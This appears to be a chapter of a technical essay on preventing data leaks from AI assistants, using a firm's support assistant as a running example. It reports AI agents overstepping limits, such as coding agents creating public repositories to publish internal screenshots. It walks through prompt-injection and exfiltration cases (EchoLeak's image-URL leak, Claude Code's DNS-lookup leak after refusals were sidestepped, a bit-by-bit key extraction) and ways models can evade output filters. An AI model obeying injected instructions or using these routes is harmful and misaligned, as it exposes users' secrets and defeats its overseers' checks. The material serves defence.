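*Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor that defends against bulk copying by rejecting any text argument longer than 10,000 characters. It also rejects any tool called more than 100 times in a session. The firm's 128-bit API key is only 32 characters long, or 0.32% of the permitted length, so it fits in a single tool call.

An attacker can extract the 128-bit key through yes-or-no answers alone by getting the assistant to say whether each bit is a 1. This takes 128 calls, which the limit of 100 would spread over two sessions. If each answer can take one of 16 values, it conveys four bits, and 32 calls are enough. The row meter stays at zero because the key was never in the database.

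Volume is therefore a poor measure of harm when the most important piece of data is small. The firm could make sensitive items count for more against the limit, for example by counting the key as more than the bucket can hold. But somebody would first have to identify and label the key, and the meter would then be an indirect way of forbidding access to it.

A limit on the number of messages has a similar weakness. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs about small agent programs, one of which may send a single message per run. That program reads its user's calendar and a password reset code, then an email from an attacker. If the email is a meeting request, the program should reply with the calendar. An injected instruction instead makes the program use its one permitted message to send the attacker the reset code. This stays within the limit,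 so the monitor allows it and then blocks the legitimate reply.

The limit is much more useful in another program from the same paper, because that program sends the calendar before it opens the attacker's email. It has already used its one message when it reads the email, so the monitor refuses any message the email could prompt, whatever its content. The proof covers only the sending tool. The program may still make requests to an inbox service whose traffic the attacker can observe, and one of those requests could carry the secret.

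### Splitting the use

The bound b + rT applies to each bucket. With k buckets, the total is k(b + rT), so an attacker with ten accounts on the unrestricted connection can copy the customer table in 9.8 days instead of 99.8. If the application gives every new conversation a full bucket, an attacker can copy the table without waiting by opening 500 conversations and reading 20 rows in each. Cooperating agents also multiply the total when each has its own bucket.

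Row-level security helps more than the meter here, because it would limit ten support workers' accounts to 400 rows in total, however long the attacker waited. Where the assistant needs wider access, the firm can apply one shared limit to all of a person's conversations and agents. That does not help against several people acting together, or one person with several stolen accounts.

A single limit for the whole table would cover those cases, but it would have to be large. The firm has 250 support workers with 40 customers each. If each worker reads 30 rows a day, the limit must be at least 7,500 rows a day. A thief who used all of it could copy the whole table in less than two days, and the workers could read nothing during that time.

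Shared budgets can also leak information about their users. *Online Allocation with Differential Privacy* (2026) considers a service that gives each query fewer tool calls when a common budget runs low. A user who gets shallower answers than usual can infer that someone else is using the service heavily. If the user knows when a colleague usually works, the drop in depth may also reveal what kind of queries that colleague is making.

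### Subtracting one total from another

So far the meter has counted what the assistant hands over, but people can also work out data that it never disclosed. Suppose the firm lets Ben see totals for Ana's customers, for planning, but not their rows. He asks for the total spending of all 40 customers and gets $61,300, then asks for the total without customer 2214 and gets $59,850. By subtracting, he learns that customer 2214 spent $1,450.

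Each query follows a rule that permits only totals, and the two answers use up two rows of any allowance. Denning and Denning, in *Data Security*, classify protections against this as inference controls, separate from access controls and flow controls. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton explain in *Secure Databases* (1979) that ordinary access control does not help because it has "no notion of a history of information already given out".

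The obvious fix is a minimum group size. The firm could refuse totals for fewer than five customers and, to prevent subtraction, for more than 35 of the 40. Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker* (1979), showed that this almost never works. Let n be the number of records and suppose that the database answers only when a group has between k and n − k members. A general tracker T is any group with between 2k and n − 2k members. For a group C that is too small to ask about, and a total q,

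$$q(C) = q(C \cup T) + q(C \cup \overline{T}) - \left[q(T) + q(\overline{T})\right]$$

where T̄ is everyone outside T. All four queries on the right are permitted. The members of C appear in both of the first two groups, while everybody else appears once, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves C.

Ben can use business customers as the tracker if he knows enough about customer 2214, such as a postcode and joining date, to single out that customer in a query.

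| Group | Customers | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | 18 | $34,100 |
| Private customers | 22 | $27,200 |
| Business customers, plus customer 2214 | 19 | $35,550 |
| Private customers, plus customer 2214 | 22 | $27,200 |

The last two totals add up to $62,750 and the first two to $61,300, and the difference is again $1,450. Ben doesn't need to know beforehand whether customer 2214 is a business, and the same tracker works for every other customer he can single out.

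Raising the minimum group size makes the database less useful long before it makes it safe. A general tracker can exist as long as the minimum is no more than a quarter of the records in the table, and a variant with two overlapping groups extends this to a third. In the full table of 10,000 customers, a minimum of 1,000 would rule out most useful questions, yet any group of 2,000 to 8,000 customers would serve as a tracker. Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues, who conclude that "compromise is straightforward and cheap", cite a result by Schlörer that often more than 99% of the possible groups qualify when the values in each category are equally common.

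### Approximate answers

If exact totals give too much away, the firm could add random errors to them. Dinur and Nissim determined in 2003 how large the errors must be. In their model, each of n people has one secret bit, such as whether they are in arrears, and an attacker can ask how many people in a chosen group have a 1. The attacker asks about many random groups, then searches for a list of n bits that fits every answer to within the known error. A list that is wrong about many people would give a noticeably wrong count for at least one group, so any list that fits is nearly right.

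They proved that this search is feasible unless the errors are at least on the order of √n. For 10,000 customers, √n is 100, so errors of a few customers would protect almost nobody against someone who can ask enough questions. According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, an explanatory article, the discovery of this attack led directly to the definition of differential privacy.

*Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) reports that the attack also worked against Diffix, a real query system that adds noise and suppresses low counts. The original attack required a complete list of client numbers. In later simulations, the researchers instead used noisy counts to infer which numbers were present.

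Limiting queries does help here when combined with noise. Dwork and Nissim explain in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that such heavy noise is needed unless the number of queries is small relative to the size of the database. A cap of 50 questions on a table of 10,000 customers could therefore allow useful answers with less noise. A cap protects much less when the answers are exact, since Ben needed only two.

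### Asking a model to judge the whole conversation

Software could instead examine each new question together with the earlier ones. In *SAFENLIDB*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this. In one of their examples, a school forbids anyone to obtain students' names together with their learning disability status. A model easily recognises a direct request for both, so the attacker asks several questions whose answers are harmless separately and combines the answers.

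Their benchmark, ShieldSQL, has 540 conversations, some harmless and some containing one of nine kinds of attack. The model receives the database's structure, the rule and the conversation so far, and decides whether answering the next question would break the rule. The researchers also trained a small model, Llama3-8B, on worked examples of this reasoning. The counts in the table are calculated from their published percentages.

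| | GPT-4o | Llama3-8B after training |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks recognised | 202 of 292 | 248 of 292 |
| Attacks by inference from totals and averages | 15 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Harmless conversations wrongly rejected | 23 of 248 | 39 of 248 |
| Overall accuracy | 79.1% | 84.6% |

Training raised the small model's accuracy from 52.4%, close to chance, to above that of a far larger model. But the trained model also rejected more harmless conversations than GPT-4o did. A rule-based check of the query's syntax had a worse trade-off. Given the correct queries, it recognised 24 of the 30 attacks that used totals and averages, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the harmless conversations. Most methods also did worse as conversations grew longer.

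GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably detect more of the attacks. But even perfect detection within a conversation would miss attacks that rely on what the user has learned elsewhere. If Ben asks for the total for 40 customers and a colleague asks for the total for 39 of them, neither conversation contains an attack, but they can subtract one total from the other to get the remaining customer's figure.

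### A budget for inference

Differential privacy avoids having to judge which questions are dangerous. It limits how much any answer can depend on one person's data, and it keeps a running total. *Private Queries with Sigma-Counting* (2025) gives the usual definition. A randomised procedure M has privacy loss of at most ε if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible outputs,

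$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

For a small ε, the answers are almost equally likely whether or not customer 2214 is in arrears, so they reveal little about that customer.

To answer a counting question this way, the database adds noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. The scale of the noise must equal the largest change one person can make to the answer, divided by the privacy loss ε. One customer changes a count by at most 1, so a privacy loss of 0.1 requires noise of scale 1/0.1 = 10. The average error is then 10 customers, and 95% of answers fall within 30 of the true count.

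Privacy losses add up, so 20 answers with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 2. The losses must be added because somebody could ask the same question 20 times and average the replies, which would cut the noise's standard deviation from about 14 to about 3. The database manager sets a privacy budget, the largest total loss allowed, and the system stops answering when the budget runs out. Like the other meters, the budget limits a total, but it measures what people could infer instead of what they received.

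*From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of such accounting, gives a formula that limits how well someone can use the answers to guess whether customer 2214 is in arrears. The probability of guessing "in arrears" when the customer is can exceed the probability of guessing it when the customer is not by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

| Total privacy loss ε | Largest possible gap between correct and false alarms |
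|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 percentage points |
| 1 | 46 percentage points |
| 2 | 76 percentage points |
| 10 | 99.99 percentage points |

These are worst cases, and a real attacker may learn far less. Still, 20 answers that each reveal almost nothing could together let an attacker make a fairly confident guess.

All users must share one budget for the data, because otherwise Ben and a colleague could pool their answers. No rate of refilling that budget is safe. If the firm allows a loss of 2 every month and the data stay the same, the bound on total loss after a year is 24.

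### Which questions can take noise

Differential privacy suits questions about many people. If Ben's manager asks how many of the 10,000 customers are in arrears and the true number is 800, an error of 10 hardly matters. Suppose the manager then asks for all customers' total spending, and the database counts at most $5,000 per customer. At a privacy loss of 0.1, the noise has a scale of $50,000, about 0.3% of a $15 million total. The same noise would obscure the $61,300 that Ana's 40 customers spent, so Ben's subtraction would no longer work.

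Differential privacy does not suit Ana, who needs the exact refund date for one customer. If the date in the row changed, the correct answer would certainly change too, and no finite ε permits that. An assistant can give planners noisy totals and support workers exact rows, but the privacy guarantee covers only the totals. The system must also add the noise before the result reaches the model. If the model has the raw rows in its context and is told to answer approximately, nothing enforces the bound.

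NIST, the US standards agency, reports that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have deployed differential privacy successfully. Using it with documents is harder. Zhang compared five systems that answer questions from private documents. Researchers tested three of them mainly at ε = 10, a value that permits nearly perfect guessing, and Zhang found no justification for it in the papers. Three of the five also state their guarantee for a single answer, so 100 answers could mean a privacy loss of up to 1,000. The guarantee also protects only one document, so for a patient with 20 records, the general bound at ε = 10 rises to 200.

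*Private-RAG* (2025) gives each document a separate budget and stops using the document once that budget is gone. This limits the total privacy loss per document, however many questions people ask. But the documents people need most become unavailable first. Zhang calculates that if a document can serve one answer and each question has a 1% chance of needing it, there is an even chance that it is gone after about 70 questions. If the chance is 25%, this takes fewer than three questions. The assistant would stop using the refund policy to answer Ana's questions before midday. It also couldn't show her the original document as its source, because displaying an identifiable document breaks the privacy guarantee.

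### Delay, cost and alarms

Ordinary meters work better against bulk copying. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) studies attackers who control one of an assistant's tools, such as a weather service, and use it to extract the assistant's saved memories. They can act only when a user calls that tool, and each step of the extraction uses another call. A cap on calls therefore severely limits how much they get each time. When the extraction reaches the cap, the software stops it with an error, which makes the attack more likely to be noticed.

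Limits on spending and calls cap the cost of a runaway task, whether an attacker or an ordinary fault caused it. The firm can calculate the maximum cost in advance if it allows for the last call going over the limit.

A meter's records can also trigger an alarm well below the limit. The software in *Persistent Billable State* compares the size of the model's input from one turn to the next. It flags an increase that exceeds a fixed amount or is large relative to the first turn, with a minimum size so that very short conversations don't trigger it constantly. The firm could do the same with rows. If Ana normally reads 30 rows a day, the alarm could flag a day with 100. It would miss a thief who takes 30 a day from her account while she is on holiday, unless it also took account of her calendar.

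The delay helps only if someone responds. With a limit of 20 rows plus 100 a day, a thief can take at most 320 of the 10,000 rows if the firm stops them after three days.

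## Whether secrets can be removed from outputs

The firm's fourth aim is to keep the API key out of every reply, email and saved note. It can keep the key away from the model, mask the key in text before the model reads it, or let the model read the key and then search its output.

Masking replaces the key with a stand-in, such as `[API_KEY]`, before a tool result enters the model's context. A model that never receives the key could only reveal it by guessing, which is practically impossible for a 128-bit key. The masking software has to recognise the key, but this is easier in the firm's own configuration file, where the key is in its ordinary form. Filtering outputs is harder because the model may have rewritten the key by then.

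Masking becomes less reliable if the assistant can run programs. If a file contains a key, a program can print the file backwards, and the masking software must then recognise the reversed key. A program can also read the file and send its contents elsewhere in one step, so the key never enters the assistant's context.

### The routes out

| Output | How a secret can leave in it |
|---|---|
| Reply text | The assistant quotes the key to whoever is reading |
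| Tool arguments | The key goes into a web search, an email or a form field |
| Files | The assistant writes the key into a note, a script or a settings file |
| Links and images | The key is part of a web address that the reader's program loads by itself |
| Network lookups | The key is part of a name that the computer asks the network to find |

The methods in the last two rows work without a click. When a chat program displays an image, it requests the image from a server, and whoever runs the server receives the image's whole address, including anything the assistant added. Before a computer connects to a named site, it looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system. That lookup can reach a server run by the name's owner even if the computer never connects.

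A filter on replies doesn't catch data that leaks by other routes. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured such leaks in tasks shared by several agents, using 1,000 scenarios and five models from 2024. Private data that the task did not require appeared in 27.2% of final outputs but in 68.8% of the messages between agents. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned an appointment confirmation with no unnecessary private data.

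When the agents' shared memory is included, 68.9% of runs had a leak somewhere. An audit of final outputs alone would have missed the leak in 41.7% of all runs, or about three-fifths of the runs that had one. The definition of a leak is strict because it counts needless sharing inside the system even if no outsider reads the message.

### How filters recognise a secret

Companies call the scanning of outgoing data "data-loss prevention". It relies on four main methods, which systems often combine.

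Exact matching compares each output with a list of known secrets, or with fingerprints computed from them. It almost never raises a false alarm for the firm's key, because another string is very unlikely to contain the same 32 characters by chance. But it can't find a secret that isn't on the list.

Pattern matching detects secrets by their format. Many services begin their keys with a fixed prefix, such as `AKIA` for Amazon's cloud or `ghp_` for GitHub. The firm's key is 32 hexadecimal characters with no prefix, and a pattern for that format would also match many checksums and record numbers. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, a report by a company that scans code for credentials, attributes half of all incidents to "generic" secrets, which lack a provider's distinctive format.

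Entropy measures how evenly a string uses its characters:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here p_i is the fraction of the string's characters that are character i. The word "password" scores 2.75 bits per character, and a random string of 32 hexadecimal characters typically scores about 3.7. A threshold between the two would catch the firm's key even if its format were unknown, but it would also flag random record numbers and miss weak passwords. Scanners apply the test to single unbroken strings because whole sentences can score higher than a key.

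Trained classifiers judge text by its wording and context. A classifier can flag "the password is the name of Ana's dog", which contains no suspicious string, or recognise that "behind with payments" means "in arrears". It can also miss secrets and flag harmless text, and its errors are harder to predict than those of pattern matching.

### When secrets are rare

A filter can have a low error rate and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the firm's assistants produce a million outputs, 100 of which contain a secret. The filter detects 95% of the secrets and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless outputs.

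| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a secret (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless (999,900) | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

Only about one alarm in 54 is correct. At two minutes per alarm, human review takes 170 hours. If the filter blocks flagged outputs automatically, it blocks 5,000 legitimate ones and still misses five secrets. Catching more of the secrets would barely improve the ratio, but reducing the false alarm rate to 0.01% would make about half of the alarms correct. Exact matching can achieve this rate for secrets the firm has listed.

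A search for real leaks had a similar problem. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. A keyword search, intended only as a broad first pass, flagged 8,679 of them. Closer analysis of the text and code left 3,156, running those in a sandbox left 1,427, and human reviewers confirmed 520, or 6% of the skills first flagged. The researchers did not look further at the 8,343 skills that matched no keyword, so the study can't show how many leaks the keywords missed.

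### Why the model can get around a filter

More accurate filters would reduce both kinds of error, but there is also a limit in principle.

1. A filter judges an output by its form, whether that form is a string, a pattern or a wording that a classifier has learned to recognise.
2. The same datum can take unboundedly many forms.
3. A model that has the datum can write it in a new form, including one that the recipient has suggested.
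4. Therefore, a filter that lets varied and useful text through will also let through some outputs that carry the datum.

The table shows whether the secret can be removed from each of four outputs. In the third output the secret is the API key, and in the other three it is that customer 2214 is in arrears.

| Output | Exact match or pattern | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: "2214 has fallen behind with payments" | Misses it | Probably catches it |
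| Translation: "Kunde 2214 ist im Zahlungsverzug" | Misses it | Catches it if it handles German |
| The key in four emails, eight characters in each | Misses it unless it joins the emails | Misses it unless it joins the emails |
| The courier's collection day, chosen according to the arrears | Misses it | Misses it |

A better classifier helps with the first two cases. To catch the split key, the filter needs access to earlier messages, because eight characters look much like an order number. In the collection-day case, any filter that reads only the output will fail, as will a monitor that watches a single run.

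Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, turned the third premise into a proof about filters that judge an output by its meaning. Let P be the set of permitted outputs and g any reversible way of rewriting text. If an output x is forbidden because of what it means, then g(x) must be forbidden too for a reader who can reverse g:

$$x \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; g(x) \notin P$$

But g could be a code in which "Your parcel is on its way" stands for "Customer 2214 is in arrears". A filter without information about which codes the reader has must then block the sentence about the parcel. The same is true of every other sentence, so the filter must allow every sentence or none.

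The proof is less damaging than it sounds. It treats a sentence as forbidden whenever some reader might decode it into something forbidden, although a message about a parcel rarely has a hidden meaning. It also assumes that the model can rewrite text in any way and that the reader knows the code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged that models made mistakes at such tasks and that GPT-4 would struggle to release text one bit at a time, but they expected later models to manage it. A current model with a code tool can do such conversions easily.

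The theorem also doesn't cover filters that examine the prompt along with the output, which might detect a request to encode something. Glukhov and colleagues reply that the request can be a program, and by Rice's theorem no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do. They concede that Rice's theorem strictly concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, but checking real programs is still difficult.

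Another attack, the mosaic prompt, gets around even a filter with a perfect list of forbidden outputs. A user asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them afterwards, so a filter that examines one conversation at a time never has all the pieces. In the extreme case, a filter that permits only two different replies still lets a user extract a secret one bit at a time, though a limit on calls can slow this down.

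Glukhov and colleagues describe an exception in which the provider permits only fixed templates for prompts and outputs and checks every combination beforehand. That could work for a refund notice with one blank for the date, but it would not let the assistant answer an unusual complaint.

### Accidents and coding agents

Defenders of filters usually argue that most leaks are accidental. A key that leaks by accident isn't deliberately disguised and usually appears exactly as a program stored it, so a filter can look for that form.

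Chen and colleagues' study of skills supports this. They attribute 84% of the issues they found to careless developers. The most common vulnerability, in 1,007 of 1,371 cases, was a line of code, often left over from debugging, that printed a credential. In an ordinary program, such a line writes the credential to a screen or a log. An agent's software adds the printed text to the model's context, where anyone using the agent can ask for it. Exact matching on tool results would catch a listed credential before the model read it.

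Much of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, because they work alongside the files where developers keep credentials. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025. It found that 3.2% of changes made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. GitGuardian cautions that developers still decide what to accept and publish. Projects built with coding agents may also connect to more outside services and so use more keys, which would widen the gap even if agents were no more likely than people to expose any given key.

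In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported a leak that came from an access control. When Claude Code asks permission to run a command, the developer can choose "don't ask again". Claude Code then saves the approved command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder. A developer who later publishes the folder also publishes any password saved there. According to KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026), Apiiro found 2,539 real secrets in 1,994 public repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives a lower total, with 1,122 in the local settings files and 1,160 in other places, including older versions of projects and saved conversations.

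Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, so a better model doesn't solve the problem. But the passwords are plain text in a known file, so a scanner that checks projects before publication could find many of them.

Ordinary secret scanners do not read text inside pictures, so they would have been little use in another case. The security company Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in public GitHub repositories, and Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that they included billing records. Developers had asked their agents for before-and-after pictures of a change. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains that GitHub's command-line tool could not attach images to a proposed change,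 so the agents created new public repositories for the images and linked to them. In 93% of cases the repository also belonged to an employee's personal account, which the company's checks would not have covered.

Models can also copy sensitive text from screenshots into the arguments of tool calls, as *VisualLeakBench* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) documents. A filter that ran before the call would then have text to examine rather than an image. Scanning repositories afterwards would miss some leaks. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, points out that agents can expose secrets in short-lived outputs that nobody stores in a form a scanner could examine.

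### Leaks through permitted routes

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed an attack that got past filters on both input and output. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary business request. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material. It follows the email's instructions and puts confidential details into the address of an image in its reply. The employee's program loads the image automatically, which sends the details to the outsider.

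Microsoft had protections at several points. A classifier looked for injected instructions but missed those in the email because of its ordinary wording. An output filter removed outside links but did not recognise one standard way of writing them. A browser rule allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch content from other addresses on request. Copilot read only material the employee was entitled to read, and the employee's program contacted only an approved address.

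Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it in May 2025, before they published it in June, and knew of no attack on a customer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The paper also describes a similar flaw in ChatGPT's research agent, which has since been fixed. In that case, the request to the attacker came from the provider's servers, so the customer's network monitoring might not have recorded it. In *ForcedLeak*, Willison describes how researchers got Salesforce's assistant to put customers' email addresses into an image URL.

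In the Claude Code case, CVE-2025-55284, the data left through a network lookup. Claude Code normally asked the developer before running a command, but it ran commands it treated as safe without asking, including some that looked up names on the network. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, the finder's own account, describes how instructions hidden in a source file could make the agent read a credential and put it in the name to be looked up. The lookup then sent the credential to the attacker. The model refused the first, direct attempts, but a more roundabout request worked.

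Anthropic received the report on 26 May 2025 and fixed the flaw by 6 June. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), a public vulnerability record, attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". The list classified commands by what they normally do. A lookup sends its argument to someone else, but it seems harmless because it changes nothing on the computer.

### Limiting the destinations

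A destination allow-list blocks outgoing traffic to any destination not on the list. Unlike a filter, it does not have to recognise the secret, so rewriting or encrypting the secret doesn't help an attacker whose server is not on the list. For Ana's assistant, the firm could allow only the database, the ticket system and the mail server. It could also turn off automatic image loading and refuse DNS lookups for all other names.

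Data can still leak through the destinations on an allow-list. EchoLeak used an approved service as a relay, as did the agents at OpenAI that reached the internet through a shared package service. Some approved sites also let anyone publish. Until a fix in 2026, Claude Code's tool for reading web pages was pre-approved for all of huggingface.co, where people share AI models. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that this included pages controlled by attackers, so the agent could request them without asking the developer. An allow-list for such a site should name particular accounts or pages.

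An assistant that does open-ended research can't work from a short list of approved web addresses, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes that listing every safe address is impractical. Even a short list doesn't determine which data may go to which approved recipient, so it would not have stopped customer 2214's record from reaching customer 2290.

### Placeholders

Often the model needs to refer to a value but doesn't need to know it. Before the database result enters the context, the application can replace customer 2214's name with `[NAME_1]` and email address with `[EMAIL_1]`, and keep the real values in a table that the model can't read. The assistant writes "Dear [NAME_1]" and the application fills in the name just before sending. If the model never received the name in any form, it can't paraphrase, translate or encode it in a way that an output filter would miss.

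Replacement is reliable for a database column because the application knows what the column contains. It is less reliable for a free-text ticket, where the customer may have typed a name, a telephone number and a description of a recent operation. The software must recognise each of these on the way in, using the same methods as any other filter and making the same errors. Even if it hides every name, a remaining detail, such as a job that only one person in town has, can still identify the person.

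The model can't use a placeholder for anything that depends on the hidden value. For example, it can't determine whether `[DATE_1]` falls before the refund deadline. The application can calculate the answer and supply "within the deadline", but that reveals some information about the date.

The step that replaces placeholders with the real values needs its own access check. If an injected instruction gets the assistant to write `[EMAIL_1]` in a message to a stranger, an application without this check will fill in the real address. The application should restore each value only in approved fields and for approved recipients, much like the rule Dong and colleagues proposed for tool arguments.

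### Credentials the model never sees

A credential is the best candidate for removal, because the model needs what the key can do and almost never needs its characters. A credential broker is a component outside the model that keeps the keys and adds them to outgoing requests. Suppose the firm's API key belongs to a payment company, and the firm now wants the assistant to issue refunds. The model might write:

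```
{"name": "call_service",
 "input": {"connector": "payments", "action": "refund", "order": "A-118"}}
```

The broker looks up the connector, finds the payment company's address and the key, attaches the key and sends the request. The model receives only the response.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a broker sold by their own company. In September 2026 they ran code in the environment that an agent would use and looked for the credentials. They searched the environment variables and 12 file locations where programs often keep keys, and called three services that send back whatever they receive. They also made a GitHub request that required a credential, and it succeeded although the code had no key. None of the other tests revealed one. The successful request served as a control, because code with no network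 connection would also have leaked nothing. All 16 checks gave the expected security result.

One connector failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request. The service rejected the request, and no key leaked. The evidence is still limited, because there were only sixteen checks and Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects to another site or a configured service that an attacker had taken over. A service might also repeat the key in an error message. The broker can search each response for the key, and exact matching works well because the broker knows what the key is. An attacker who controlled the service could disguise the key to get past this search, but would already have it.

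Many systems still lack this separation. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers. Of these, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, the standard behind delegated access tokens. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in public MCP configuration files, including 2,117 that still worked, and noted that popular setup guides often tell developers to put keys there.

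A broker doesn't prevent an assistant from misusing a credential it can't see. Suppose a ticket from customer 2290 contains an injected instruction to refund an order for which no refund is due. The assistant, again a confused deputy, writes a well-formed call to the payments connector, and the broker attaches the key and sends the request to the right company. The firm loses the money even though no output contains the secret and every destination is approved.

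Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to score such threats before and after adding a broker, on a scale up to 25. The score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connector with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. Another vendor, Akeyless, likewise acknowledges in its documentation, *Prompt Injection Protection for AI Agents*, that its product does not stop an agent from following bad instructions with valid permissions. Akeyless issues credentials that expire quickly, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen one but does not stop the assistant from requesting a bad refund while the credential is valid.

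The firm therefore has to limit what the key can do. If the payment company supports it, the firm can use a key that permits refunds only to the card used for the purchase and only up to the purchase price. The firm can also check for an approved return before the broker sends the request, and have a person approve large refunds. An injected instruction could still trigger a refund that meets these conditions, but it could not send the money to a stranger's card.

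## Whether data can be withdrawn after the model has read it

The firm's fifth aim is to withdraw data that the assistant has already read. When a customer moves from Ana to her colleague Ben, the firm wants Ana's assistant to stop holding data about that customer. An access check can refuse the next query, but it doesn't remove existing copies. Somebody has to remove each copy separately, and the terms people use for this mean different things.

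Revocation ends a permission for future requests. If an administrator changes `assigned_to` for customer 2214 from Ana to Ben, the database stops returning the row to Ana, but the row still exists and Ben can read it.

Deletion takes a record out of ordinary use. If Ana deletes the note her assistant saved about customer 2214 but still has permission to read that customer's row, the assistant could write the same note again the next day.

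Erasure removes the data and its copies so that nobody can recover them. Deletion often leaves data recoverable, because many databases only mark a record as deleted and leave its contents on the disk. Erasure can leave permissions unchanged. A rule that lets Ana read a folder of tickets still applies after the firm erases every ticket in it.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data, but it has no effect on stored copies of that data. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) describes models that had unlearned a set of facts and then received a persistent memory. With one unlearning method, their score on questions about those facts rose from 16.8% to 30.1% once they could use the memory, though for Llama-3.1-8B the average rise was slight.

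### The copies of one row

At 10:00 Ana asks about customer 2214. The database returns the row, and the application adds it to the model's context. At 10:05 an administrator reassigns the customer to Ben. A query from Ana's session at 10:06 returns nothing, because the row policy compares `assigned_to` with Ana's name on every query. (If the firm had written her permission into an access token valid for an hour, queries might have kept working until the token expired.) But if Ana asks for the customer's email address at 10:07, the model can still answer from the row in its context.

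By the end of the day, the row may exist in all of these places.

| Copy | Who holds it | How long it lasts | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | The firm's application | Until the conversation ends | Leaving out the row and whatever the model wrote from it, or starting a new session |
| Summary made when the context grew too long | The application, or the provider if it stores the conversation | As long as the conversation | A new summary, written only from text Ana may still read |
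| Provider's cache | The model provider | Up to about a day | Expiry |
| Provider's logs | The model provider | Often 30 to 90 days | Expiry, or an agreement made beforehand not to keep them |
| Application traces | The firm, or a monitoring company it uses | As long as the firm chooses | Deleting the trace |
| Tool logs | Whoever runs each tool | As long as each operator chooses | A separate request to each operator |
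| Lasting memory | The firm, or the company that hosts the memory | Until somebody deletes it | Deleting the note and every note based on it |
| Search embeddings | The firm, or the company that hosts the index | Often until somebody rebuilds the index | Rebuilding the index, or destroying its encryption key |
| Backups | The firm and its suppliers | Months or years | Expiry, or destroying the encryption key |
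| Training set and trained model | Whoever trains the model | As long as the data and the model exist | Deleting the record and retraining the model |

The application can leave the row out of the next request, but that may not be enough if the model has already used it in a reply. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives an example in which a model received only the last five messages of a conversation. The user's first message, which said that they lived in Paris, had dropped out of the context by the last reply. That reply still reflected where the user lived because an earlier answer had carried the information forward. A summary of Ana's conversation could carry the refund date forward in the same way.

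The provider's cache stores intermediate calculations on text the model has just processed, so that the provider can reuse them when another request begins with the same text. Once the application leaves the row out of its requests, the cache cannot put it back into the context, but the calculations remain on the provider's machines until they expire.

Developers keep traces to find out why an assistant went wrong, but these are easy to overlook when data has to be deleted. Traces need detail to be useful, and according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), they can include retrieved documents, tool outputs, memory operations and final responses. The trace from 10:00 would therefore still contain customer 2214's row after the application had deleted the conversation.

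The last copy in the table exists only if somebody trains a model on the firm's data. Exact removal then requires retraining all or part of the model without the row. Faster methods adjust the model's weights instead, but Ohrimenko notes that researchers have sometimes still extracted the supposedly unlearned data.

### How long model providers keep it

How long the provider keeps its copies depends on the contract, the model and the features the firm uses. In November 2026 OpenAI kept logs for abuse monitoring for up to 30 days. Its Responses interface also stored each response for at least 30 days by default. OpenAI kept saved conversations, files and search indexes until the customer deleted them. OpenAI does not train its models on data sent through its developer interface unless the customer opts in.

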